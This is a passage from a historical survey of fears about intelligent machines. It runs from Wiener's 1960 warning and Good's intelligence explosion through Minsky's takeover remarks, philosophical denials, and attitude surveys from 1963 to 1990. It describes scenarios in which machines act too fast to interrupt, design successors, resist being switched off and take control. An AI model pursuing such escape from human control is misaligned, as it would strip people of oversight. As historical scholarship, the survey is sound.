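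4. It acts so fast, or so irrevocably, that people discover what it is doing too late to interfere.
5. Where the rule and the wish differ, people therefore get what the rule rewards, and the harm is done before they can correct it.

The gap between what a machine is scored on and what people want does no damage in a board game, because the players only want to win by the rules. Wiener then imagined generals using the same kind of machine to plan a war, after it had learned from practice wars with a scoring system. If the scores did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while losing everything the country cared about, including its survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it, even though the broom has no malice. Wiener concluded that if people cannot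 interrupt a machine, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The people who built computers in the 1940s had said that a computer does exactly what its programmers tell it. Wiener agreed, and argued that this obedience is the source of the danger. He also considered it irrelevant whether machines can think or feel, the question that occupied Jefferson and Turing, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal does the same damage either way.

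The step about speed is the easiest to challenge. A badly worded goal does little harm if someone is watching and can switch the machine off, and engineers can slow it down, make it ask permission or limit what it controls. But each of these safeguards makes the machine less useful to its owner. A general who insists on checking every decision of a fast machine can fight only as fast as those checks allow. Wiener compared the broader problem to slavery, arguing that people want a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

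Wiener described how a disaster could happen if people wrote a poor rule and gave a machine enough power to act on it, but he did not estimate how likely this was. In many ordinary uses, people would discover the poor rule with little harm and fix it. His scenario also differs greatly from Turing's, in which machines take control, because Wiener's machine has only the power that people give it. Still, Wiener's argument covers the first part of takeover fear, the loss of control, using assumptions that an engineer in 1960 could check.

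### Samuel's refutation

One of those engineers, Arthur Samuel of IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), which Wiener had used as an example. Samuel replied within months, in Science in September 1960, under Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel granted that a program might one day rewrite its own rules, and that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

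Whether this refutes Wiener depends on what "put in" means. If it means that the output follows from the program and the data, Samuel was right about the computers of the time, but in that sense programmers also put in every software bug. If it means that the programmer foresaw the output, Samuel's own work is the best evidence against it. He had reported in 1959 that his program could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. He had supplied the rules, a list of features to look at and a method for adjusting their importance, but he was not a good enough checkers player to have supplied the winning play. If "put in" means that the programmer wanted the output, Samuel was assuming what Wiener had questioned.

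Wiener's argument requires only a machine whose results follow from its instructions but surprise the people who gave them, and Samuel's reply does not rule out such a machine. Samuel did refute the idea of a machine that rebels, a correction Wiener had invited by talking of genies and slaves. Samuel was also right that programmers cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine, though Wiener had said much the same in 1950.

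Samuel allowed for one apparent exception, "neural nets", which were then mostly a proposal. Training would set the connections between a net's simple units, and because nobody would know exactly what those connections were, the net's behaviour would be unpredictable and so potentially dangerous. He was not worried, because the largest nets anyone could build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural nets larger than those he described.

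Both men understood learning machines about as well as anyone alive, and they hardly disagreed about how the checkers program worked. They disagreed about how far people can foresee the consequences of their own instructions and about what they would trust such a machine to do, so more instruction in computing would not have brought them to agree.

### Eiseley's hawk

In *The Bird and the Machine*, an essay in *The Immense Journey* (1957), the American anthropologist Loren Eiseley describes reading The New York Times at breakfast and thinking of birds. The headline he is reading is "What Next in the Attributes of Machines?", and the suggested answer is that they might gain the power to reproduce themselves.

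Most of the essay is a memory of an expedition in the high country of the American West, where Eiseley had orders to catch live birds for a zoo. One night he crept into an abandoned cabin with a ladder and a lamp and reached for a pair of sparrow hawks on a shelf. The male bit Eiseley's thumb, and in the struggle the female escaped through a hole in the roof. In the morning Eiseley took the male out of its box and, without quite admitting to himself what he was doing, laid it on the grass. The bird lay still for a long minute and then flew out of sight. Its mate, who must have been circling for hours, gave a cry of joy from far above.

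Back at breakfast, Eiseley recalls a statement that there seems to be nothing in a human being that science could not duplicate, and he doesn't dispute it. He admits that an electronic mouse, running a maze towards cheese it cannot taste, does better on its second run than a living mouse. But he says the machine "does not bleed, ache" or circle for hours, desperately hoping to find out what has become of another machine, and has none of the joy that sends a bird crying and dancing through the air.

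Eiseley's list resembles Jefferson's, but where Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel, Eiseley says only that machines do not. That leaves open whether they will in the future, as Butler's Erewhonian sage had pointed out. Eiseley also says nothing more about machines that reproduce themselves, the news that prompted his essay. Having conceded that a machine can run a maze, he changes the subject instead of answering the claim that machines will surpass people at mental work.

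For some readers, though, the new subject may be what troubled them. Turing thought people wanted to be superior because they were afraid of losing their commanding position. Eiseley shows little attachment to that position. He says he sometimes thinks the most beautiful sight in the world might be the birds taking over New York after the last man has run away. He prizes a hawk above the machine, though it cannot write a sonnet or do a sum, and nobody thinks less of the hawk's joy because people are cleverer. Someone who fears that human life will be worth less once machines think better can find an answer here, because on this view a life's value never depended on its rank in intelligence.

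Eiseley's argument offers no answer to a clerk who has lost his job or to anyone worried by Wiener's war machine, and the hawk's story is not comforting either. The hawk fought bravely but lost to a more intelligent animal, a man with a lamp and a ladder, because, as Eiseley observes, it mistook his hand for the enemy and missed the eyes behind it. Its courage saved its mate, but its captor freed it the next morning only because he had looked it in the eye and felt "a faint embarrassment". By Eiseley's account, a machine would have had no such feeling.

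## Forecasts of superhuman machines and denials that they are possible, 1961–1982

Artificial intelligence got its name the year before Eiseley published his essay. According to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024), John McCarthy, a computer scientist, invented the term for a workshop that met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Over the next 25 years, people in and around the new field predicted when machines would overtake people, while philosophers argued that machines never could.

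### Burck's three fears

In *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Gilbert Burck, a staff writer at the business magazine Fortune, described three worries about computers. The first, raised by newspaper columnists, was mass unemployment. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people would be humiliatingly inferior. The third was that people would let computers make important moral and social decisions because the machines' answers looked so neat. Burck thought the third worry would no longer matter if machines surpassed people, because they would also have better judgement. But a clever machine can still pursue the wrong goal, as Wiener had argued four years earlier.

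Burck dealt with unemployment in a few lines, predicting that computers would keep the American economy growing. On the other two fears he consulted researchers, who disagreed even about what they had already achieved. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. With three years left, he stood by his prediction. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He thought a machine capable of reasonable conversation might take five years if researchers worked hard, but might never be built if they loafed.

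Arthur Samuel was again reassuring. His checkers program now beat him consistently, but he put this down to its memory, accuracy and speed. That explains his losses, but it doesn't show that people wouldn't lose at other things in the same way. Samuel also said people would remain superior to machines because they had to understand intelligence before they could instruct a machine in it. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

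Burck added an estimate that the parts for such a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per brain cell and 1 cent per connection. That total is wrong. The article assumed 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion, well under half of what the Apollo moon programme eventually cost. Samuel's main point still holds, because nobody knew how to connect the parts.

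Burck's sources were more worried about people handing decisions over to machines. The psychologist Ulric Neisser said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". He worried because machines lacked human feeling, which other people found reassuring. He thought an intelligence with no emotional basis was harmless in technical work but dangerous in military or moral decisions. In Science, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had raised Wiener's worry about military machines too fast for people to check.

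Burck replied that a company that handed its responsibilities to a machine would soon lose out to its competitors. That would happen if the machine made bad decisions and the damage showed up in the company's accounts. But if the machine made good enough decisions much faster than people could, the companies that kept people in charge would lose out instead. Armies may not find out which choice was right until there is a war.

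### Good's intelligence explosion

Samuel assumed that people would always have to show machines how to design other machines. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, had asked in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, what would happen once machines could design machines better than people could. He wrote that the result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

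In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how a superhuman machine might be built. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much money would then probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more would produce one with that of a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed 1978 as the date for all this. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

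Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself if people designed it.
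4. The better machines could design better ones still, and the repetition would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen before the end of the century.

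Someone can accept all these steps and still doubt that anyone will build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good replied with a guess that whoever could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent "at double the cost". The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), adds two conditions. Intelligence must be comparable between systems, and the process must not be stopped, for example by a disaster or a decision not to go ahead.

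An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, on some scale where that makes sense, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But improvements might get harder to find, so that the first successor is 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Then every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good's steps don't establish which case is closer to the truth.

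The argument is mainly about machines surpassing people. Takeover comes up only in the proviso about docility, which people who quote the passage often omit, as the film-maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The proviso is a weak safeguard, because people who rely on a machine to tell them how to control it must already trust it.

Good nevertheless opened his 1965 article by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", and that people were lemmings. Barrat quotes his reason, which was that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Good's fear had grown because of what he expected governments to do rather than anything he had learned about computers.

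### Clarke, Minsky and Jastrow

Academics largely overlooked Good's article at the time, according to Chalmers, but the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought it to Playboy's readers in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968). Clarke quoted Good's remark that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. He replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'".

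Clarke thought the computers of the day gave people a false sense of security. He compared people who enjoyed stories about stupid computers sending out bills for $1,000,000,004.95 to a maker of buggy whips in 1900 who cheered up whenever he saw a broken-down car. The comparison applies to anyone reassured by using computers. A clerk who spends her day correcting a bad machine learns a lot about that machine but very little about later ones.

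Clarke called the fears about jobs "both well grounded and premature". He quoted Burck's prediction about economic growth and expected it to hold for some decades, but thought that historians of the late 21st century, "human and otherwise", would find it funny. He expected the last human workers to be gardeners, handymen and others whose jobs need dexterity and adaptability more than high intelligence. He concluded that societies should plan for full unemployment.

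Clarke was more cheerful about control. He imagined perhaps a million people living on a planet that had mostly gone back to wilderness, while the machines pursued their own purposes. He saw no reason why this couldn't last for centuries, and offered the Amish of Pennsylvania as a remote analogy. But the Amish prosper inside a more powerful society because that society leaves them alone, and Clarke didn't explain why the machines would leave humans alone.

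Clarke and The Harvard Crimson (1968) both quoted a passage in which Minsky said it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

Two years later Life magazine printed much more alarming words under Minsky's name. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and asked researchers what would come next. He quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, was "from three to eight years" away, and that it would reach genius level within months. Many of Minsky's colleagues told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. The article also quoted Minsky as saying that people might never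 regain control once computers got it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach was a careless reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and felt sure at one point that the robot was thinking the same thing he was. Nilsson (2010), who helped to build Shakey (the correct spelling), describes a vehicle that moved between rooms with low walls and large objects in them, while a separate computer ran most of its programs over a radio link. The timetable is the most doubtful part of the quotation, since in 1964 Minsky had been talking about thirty years. The worry about control is easier to accept as Minsky's own, because it fits the passage that Clarke and the Crimson had already printed.

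The article also contains a good answer to people who would simply unplug a dangerous machine. Minsky told Darrach that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply", and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Wiener's machine was too fast to interrupt, but by Minsky's argument a slow one would be just as dangerous if people had come to depend on it.

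Darrach found that most of the scientists who dismissed talk of independent computers were hardware engineers. Other experts expected such computers, including Ross Quillian, who worked on computer memory and was calm about the prospect. He hoped that people and machines would collaborate, but said that if he had to choose sides, his loyalties would go to intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". Experts may therefore be unafraid of a takeover either because they don't expect one or because they wouldn't mind it.

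Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, didn't seem to mind the prospect of superhuman machines much either. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, published in Time in 1978, he calculated that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, and expected it to begin to match the human brain in the 1990s. He answered the objection that computers have no drives by saying that programmers could supply them. Samuel had given his checkers program a "will to win" by making it look further ahead when it was losing.

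Jastrow expected people and computers to work as partners at first, but "not … very long", because computers kept improving and brains did not. But a few paragraphs later he estimated that the new silicon species would take about a million years to evolve. He based the first estimate on the history of computers and the second on the history of life. When he expanded on the idea in a book, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that he had treated evolution as an inevitable progression towards bigger brains, with silicon as the next step. The objection is fair, though it doesn't affect the trend in computing. A more serious problem with relying on that trend is that running a poor program on a faster computer doesn't improve its answers.

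No machine had reached general human intelligence by 2000, the last of the predicted dates. This discredits the timetables but doesn't refute Good's argument, because none of its steps depends on a date.

### Arguments that machines cannot think

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel that no machine could equal a human mind. Gödel had shown that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. The statement amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". Consistent rules cannot prove it, because a proof would lead to a contradiction, so the statement is true. Lucas reasoned that every computer anyone might build follows a set of formal rules, so for each one there is a statement that it cannot prove but that a person can see is true.

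The weak step in the argument is the claim that the person can see that the statement is true. To know that, she would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about a very large program. She can show only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the computer can prove that too. Even if Lucas was right, his computer fails only at statements of arithmetic specially constructed so that it can't prove them. Good would have to change "every intellectual activity" to "nearly every", but the machine could still win at chess, run a factory or plan a war.

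Psychologists' doubts were less abstract and came from the complexity of human behaviour. Burck mentions research by George Miller of Harvard, with Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, suggesting that people had more motives, organised in more complex ways, than anyone had assumed. Neisser doubted that programmers could easily add such motives to a problem-solving program. In Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, the MIT physicist Herbert Teager went further and predicted that people would one day laugh at the idea of a machine with humanlike intelligence, as they laugh at Descartes for placing the centre of the mind in the pineal gland.

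People are intricate and therefore hard to copy, but a machine could outdo them without copying them. Clarke's example was the aeroplane, which flies better than a bird and is made of different materials. One researcher told Burck that people might not want a machine cluttered with human emotions. An employer replacing a bookkeeper with a machine, for instance, wouldn't need the machine to have the bookkeeper's mixed motives.

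The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument that, if correct, would set the greatest limits on what machines can do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to explicit facts. He argued that people mostly rely on skills and habits that they have because they have bodies, needs and a place in a society. A driver, for example, notices a child by the road without going through a list of everything in view. Writing this know-how down as rules would require further rules for when to apply the first ones, and so on without end. AI researchers were already having this trouble. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to get across that when Mary had a little lamb, "she didn't have it for lunch".

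If Dreyfus was right, people would keep any work that depends on noticing what matters. Good's machine would probably never start designing better machines, because that takes the same kind of judgement. But the argument applies only to machines that work with explicit symbols. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might itself be a mechanical system that works in some other way, as a network of simple connected units does. Engineers could try to build such a network, and they later did. Dreyfus's argument also gave filing clerks little reassurance, since a great deal of office work already consisted of applying explicit rules to explicit facts.

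John Searle, another Berkeley philosopher, was willing to assume that a machine could do everything Dreyfus had said it could not. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters, which he could not read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters and passes back the ones the book prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

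Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the fear of machines hardly depends on who is right. The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so the room could replace everyone who answers letters in Chinese for a living. Chalmers likewise says of Good's argument that machines which produce superintelligent results will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. Searle's argument can reassure only people who fear that a machine which talks like a person must have a mind like one.

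### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had a different kind of objection. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. The program understood nothing, but according to Clarke's article in Playboy, 60% of the patients who talked to one such program refused to believe afterwards that it wasn't a human psychiatrist. Weizenbaum was dismayed that people confided in his program and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

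In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. A judge or a therapist needs wisdom and respect for the person in front of her, and he thought these came from living a human life. He objected to handing over decisions in the way Burck had described, and his objection would hold even if the machine's decisions were good. But if a machine's verdicts were fairer, keeping human judges would mean convicting more innocent people, and someone who cannot afford a therapist might prefer a program to nothing. The argument also gives no one a reason to feel safe, because people often do things they ought not to do.

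Weizenbaum also distrusted appeals to understanding. Some years later he reviewed a book by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck in The New York Review of Books. He opened with a passage about those who "understand the real dimensions of the revolution", left out which revolution it meant, and remarked that Goebbels could have said it about Nazism. The comparison was unkind, but people who tell the public that it must understand a new technology do sometimes mean that it must accept it.

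### Rosenblatt against reassurance

In Time's *The Mind in the Machine* (1982), the essayist Roger Rosenblatt accepted that machines could never equal people but thought it was a mistake to keep saying so. He began with ELIZA and a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan the year before. He wrote that a great deal of intellectual effort, "mostly by the computer scientists themselves", was going into assuring everyone that no machine could be as intelligent as its makers. He thought the scientists said this partly because it was true and partly because they wanted older people, who had not grown up with computers, to feel that they still had a place in the world.

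The first of his two reasons for thinking it true was intricacy, which he supported by quoting Dreyfus and a poem by Marianne Moore. He wrote that a machine would be man's equal when it could "smile at an enemy, cheat at cards and pray in church" on the same day.

Rosenblatt's other reason was that computers had no desires. They had simulated the Apollo 11 flight, steered the spacecraft, fired the descent rocket and signaled to Neil Armstrong that he had five seconds to decide whether to land. But in Rosenblatt's view, people got to the moon because they wanted to go there. He concluded that whether machines should think was not really a moral question, and that they should think as much as they can because they can only think "in limited terms".

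He was right that the Apollo computers had no wish to see the moon, but they did their part because NASA wanted to go there. Similarly, a computer can replace a clerk without wanting to, if an employer wants lower costs. Good had also pointed out in 1962 that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated. Such a missile is just as dangerous to a ship's crew whether or not it really wants to hit the ship.

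Rosenblatt then supposed that he and Dreyfus were wrong and that engineers could copy the whole mind in steel and plastic. He wrote that people would still want more, because "a machine is an answer, and we are a question". But a complete copy of a person would want more too, so he contradicted his own supposition. He argued that nobody can put human yearning into silicon because nobody knows where it comes from. Yet people can produce a trait without knowing its source, as they did when they bred dogs for loyalty over thousands of years.

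Rosenblatt's case against reassurance doesn't depend on any of this. He doubted that anyone but "a handful of zealots and hysterics" seriously believed that machines endangered the human mind. He thought people told themselves the story as they tell ghost stories, to put their minds at rest afterwards, and that a mind at rest learns nothing about what computers can do. Some humanists worried that a computer would beat every chess master before the end of the century, and he answered, "So what?" Others consoled themselves that a computer could not be Mozart, and he answered, "Who ever thought so?" Both groups saw people and computers as competitors, and a scientist who reassured them that people were still ahead encouraged them to keep thinking that way.

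Rosenblatt wanted people to use the computer to measure how well they can think "in certain areas", just as other machines show how fast they can move and how much they can lift. He blamed romanticism for the idea that the human mind has no limits, which he thought left people swinging between self-pity and self-exaltation. People who learned what a computer can and cannot do would see that its power and the mind's are both finite, in different ways. He thought this sense of proportion would increase their confidence more than any promise that they were safe from robots.

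Rosenblatt's argument is a good one, though he left part of it unstated. If people's self-respect depends on machines being unable to do something, it lasts only until a machine does it. Someone who had learned that a computer can play strong chess by searching through moves very fast could watch it beat the world champion without thinking less of people. Knowing what machines can do might therefore reduce the fear of being surpassed for longer than reassurance would. Rosenblatt had no evidence that it does, and he admitted that the wider effect was "anybody's guess".

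Knowing that a machine's powers are finite does little to ease the other fears. Such a machine could still do damage, as a flood does, or far surpass people, as people surpass mice. Rosenblatt's claim that a computer "can only go as far as you wish it to go" repeats Samuel's reply to Wiener and fails in the same way.

Rosenblatt says nothing about jobs, although one of his examples raises the question. Johann Dase, a nineteenth-century prodigy, could multiply two 100-digit numbers in his head, and governments employed him for this skill. Rosenblatt asks whether people would take Dase for a computer if he were alive in 1982. If Dase had studied what computers could do, he might have come to feel that calculation was only a small part of his mind, but he would also have learned that governments no longer needed to hire him for it.

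## Early surveys and the study of computer anxiety, 1963–1999

Rosenblatt could only guess how many people believed that machines endangered the human mind. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, had tried to find out almost twenty years earlier. In May 1963, interviewers questioned a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers. Lee described the main findings to the computer trade in *The social implications of information processing* (1966), published in Datamation, and his statistical analysis appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly in 1970.

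### Lee's two views of the computer

Few Americans in 1963 had seen a computer, and most of what they knew came from newspapers and television. Even so, they called computers "amazing" and "fantastic" and widely agreed that the machines helped business, science and the space programme. Lee called this the view of the computer as a beneficial tool.

He also found an undercurrent of unease among people who saw the computer as an independent machine that thinks. The idea filled them with awe and made them feel inferior. Noble and O'Connor later reused Lee's statements, along with some from another study, in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986). Their list includes "There's something exciting and fascinating about electronic brain machines" and "With these machines, the individual person will not count for very much anymore."

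Lee's most important finding was that these two views were independent. How useful people thought computers were did not predict how uneasy computers made them. If so, about a quarter of the population would be both more appreciative and more uneasy than average. A pollster who asked only whether people were for or against computers would miss this group or record it as undecided. Persuading people of computers' benefits, as manufacturers had been trying to do since the 1950s, might not make them less uneasy.

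Lee reported that people's unease about computers centred mainly on the idea of machines that think, rather than on lost jobs. Turing had thought this fear of being surpassed was strongest in intellectuals, and Lee found it in the general public. The finding suited IBM, whose customers' employees were worried about their jobs. But Lee did not say that people were calm about unemployment.

Lee thought ignorance was part of the problem. People believed that a computer could solve any problem and was always right, and they did not realise how much work programmers did. He admitted that the industry's enthusiasm might have encouraged these mistakes. To see whether familiarity helped, he looked at college-educated people who had no technical training and did not work with computers. Those who had come across computers indirectly, through their work or people they knew, were less likely to be uneasy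 than the rest. Unease had almost disappeared among people who worked directly with the machines. Ulric Neisser, the psychologist whom Burck had interviewed, found much the same among about 60 users of a computer system at MIT, and concluded that the public's unease was a passing phase.

This is early evidence that people familiar with computers tend to be calmer about them, but people who are frightened of computers are unlikely to take jobs that involve them, and sixty people who used a computer at MIT in 1964 were not typical of the public. The people who appreciated computers most tended to be optimistic, open to new things and interested in machinery, traits that would probably also lead them to seek computers out. Lee doubted that his result would carry over to ordinary people using programs that adapt and hold conversations, as chatbots do.

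### Canada, 1971

Canada's Department of Communications wanted to know whether people would accept a computer terminal in their homes. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports interviews with 1,030 heads of household across the country in June 1971. The probability sample was weighted to make up for people who were often out, and had a margin of error of about three percentage points. Only 13% of respondents said they had direct contact with a computer, though 72% received something at home that a computer had printed, usually a bill.

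| Statement | Agreed | Closest fear |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | Being surpassed |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | Being surpassed |
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71% | Replacement |
| Computers will make people think less | 55% | Replacement |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | Loss of control |
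| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | Loss of control |

Most of these people also liked computers, and 86% agreed that they were important in scientific research. Unemployment was the most common fear, though almost as many people (69%) agreed that computers can cause serious errors because they ignore human factors. Blue-collar workers were more likely to expect computers to cause unemployment (74%) than professionals and managers (60%), who may have understood computers better or had safer jobs. The statement about computers taking over people's lives is the closest to a fear of takeover, but someone could agree with it while thinking only of bills and data banks.

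The researchers then used factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Fears about losing control and becoming a number formed one group, and beliefs about the benefits of technology formed another, much as Lee had found. The belief that computers can think was grouped instead with other beliefs about the machine's powers, such as its accuracy. The expectation of unemployment was among the answers most closely tied to the fear of losing control. Fear in Canada therefore seems to have had more to do with jobs than with thinking machines.

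The survey also tested people's knowledge by asking them to name companies that made computers. About half could name at least one, usually IBM. People who did better tended to be less afraid of losing control, with a correlation of roughly −0.34, or about 12% of the variation in that fear. That is a fairly strong result for such a limited test. However, men and people with higher incomes were better at naming manufacturers and also less fearful in general, so the link may have little to do with knowing about computers.

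On other questions, people who seemed to know more were less favourable to computers. Those who called the computer a very efficient mathematical machine, which the researchers considered the realistic answer, expected less from it than those who called it intelligent or just another appliance. The gap was half a standard deviation, so about 69% of the people with unrealistic views were more hopeful than the average realist. Men in the cities of Ontario, British Columbia and the Maritimes worried most about the misuse of personal information, and the researchers suggested this was because they dealt more with credit cards and computerised bills. The statistical program that identified these groups tried many ways of dividing the sample and kept those that showed the strongest differences, so some patterns may be flukes.

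The researchers concluded that the people who knew least about computers were both the most fearful and the most enthusiastic, and called this a "computer prejudice" that might come from ignorance. Their results only partly support this conclusion. Pensioners and the unemployed were in both groups, but homemakers and students were only among the most fearful.

The report was more careful about what education could achieve. It said that attitudes could change where people's fears came from ignorance, but probably not where the fears were "well-founded or deeply-rooted in the psyche". It suggested that anyone trying to change how people felt about computers should perhaps think of the work as a form of therapy.

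### The United States and Australia, 1971–1984

Also in 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and Time magazine surveyed a national sample of American adults. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987), in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, report that slightly more than half of the sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent. A larger share thought computers would improve life, so some people must have held both opinions. Better-educated and richer people were more likely to say that technology had made life better. If Lee was right that approval and unease are independent, we can infer little about fear from this link between general education and approval.

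Four years later the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing ran its own survey. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* describes 843 respondents in the United States and Germany, about a third of whom had training or experience in computing. Ahl says that 36% were young people and students, but the accompanying table lists 300 adults and 543 young people, so 36% must have been the share of adults. The sample did not represent either country. The magazine did not explain how it found the respondents, but its *Interview* (1976) offered the same questionnaire as a classroom exercise in which students filled in one copy and then interviewed an adult.

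Ahl concluded that young people felt more threatened by computers than adults did. Only 40% of the young thought computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated, against 63% of adults. But nearly equal shares, 40% of the young and 37% of adults, agreed that computers dehumanise society. Fewer of the young disagreed (31% against 50%), and more were unsure. The young were also much less likely to think that nobody could escape the influence of computers. Lee had expected children who grew up with computers not to feel threatened by them. The survey gave little support for this, though few children in 1975 had yet grown up with computers.

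Creative Computing noted that 54% of adults in the AFIPS/Time survey had agreed that computers dehumanise people, and took the lower figure of 37% in its own survey as a sign that attitudes were improving. The difference more likely reflects who reads or hears about a computer magazine. The magazine did not publish separate results for people with and without computer training, which might have shown how knowledge relates to fear.

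In 1983 the Australian researcher Perry Morrison published a repeat of Lee's study. According to Noble and O'Connor, he sampled only students at the University of New England in New South Wales. The leading factor in Lee's data had been the computer as a beneficial tool, whereas in Morrison's it was a set of negative beliefs that computers put people out of work, dehumanise them, make mistakes and have power over their lives. Morrison thought attitudes might have changed since Lee's study.

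However, the leading factor is the one on which people's answers differ most consistently, not necessarily the opinion most people hold. It also depends on what the researcher asks. Twelve years before Morrison, the Canadian survey had found that fear of losing control was its leading factor, ahead of the benefits of technology, but eight of the questions in that factor were about fears and only four in the other were about benefits. Morrison's students did express a good deal of worry, but comparing them with the American public of 1963 cannot show a trend.

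Reese and his colleagues used a better sample for their own survey, telephoning 1,076 adults in Texas between February and May 1984. They asked about new communication technologies in general, including computers and interactive cable television. People with more education were somewhat more likely to expect these technologies to benefit everyone, even after the researchers allowed for age and income. But 52% of respondents thought the government would be able to use the technology to invade their privacy, and education made no detectable difference to this belief. Age, education and income together accounted for only 1% of the variation in it. The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge of computers, but their results show that more educated people can be more optimistic about who will benefit from a technology without being less afraid of the people who control it.

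### Measuring computer anxiety

In the 1980s computers arrived on the desks of students, teachers and office workers, many of whom had not asked for them. Some people felt tense at a computer or avoided it altogether. Psychologists became interested in this problem, which was more immediate than Lee's, and called it computer anxiety, or computerphobia when it was severe.

Researchers measured computer anxiety with questionnaires. Three of the most popular were a 10-item anxiety scale that formed part of a longer attitude questionnaire, the 19-item Computer Anxiety Rating Scale and the 20-item Computer Anxiety Scale. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Typical statements are about feeling apprehensive at a computer, or avoiding it for fear of making a mistake that can't be corrected. One item on the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale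 is about disliking machines that are smarter than oneself, so the scores may reflect a little of the fear of being surpassed, but they mostly measure how people expect to feel when using a computer.

Larry Rosen, a psychologist at California State University, Dominguez Hills, worked with Phyllisann Maguire in 1990 to combine the results of 81 research reports in a meta-analysis. They tested six common beliefs about computerphobic people and found that none was accurate. Computerphobic people were as likely to be young as old, and as likely to be men as women. Anxiety about mathematics or tests often went with anxiety about computers but accounted for little of it. Rosen and Maguire also concluded that experience with computers was not enough on its own to eliminate computerphobia.

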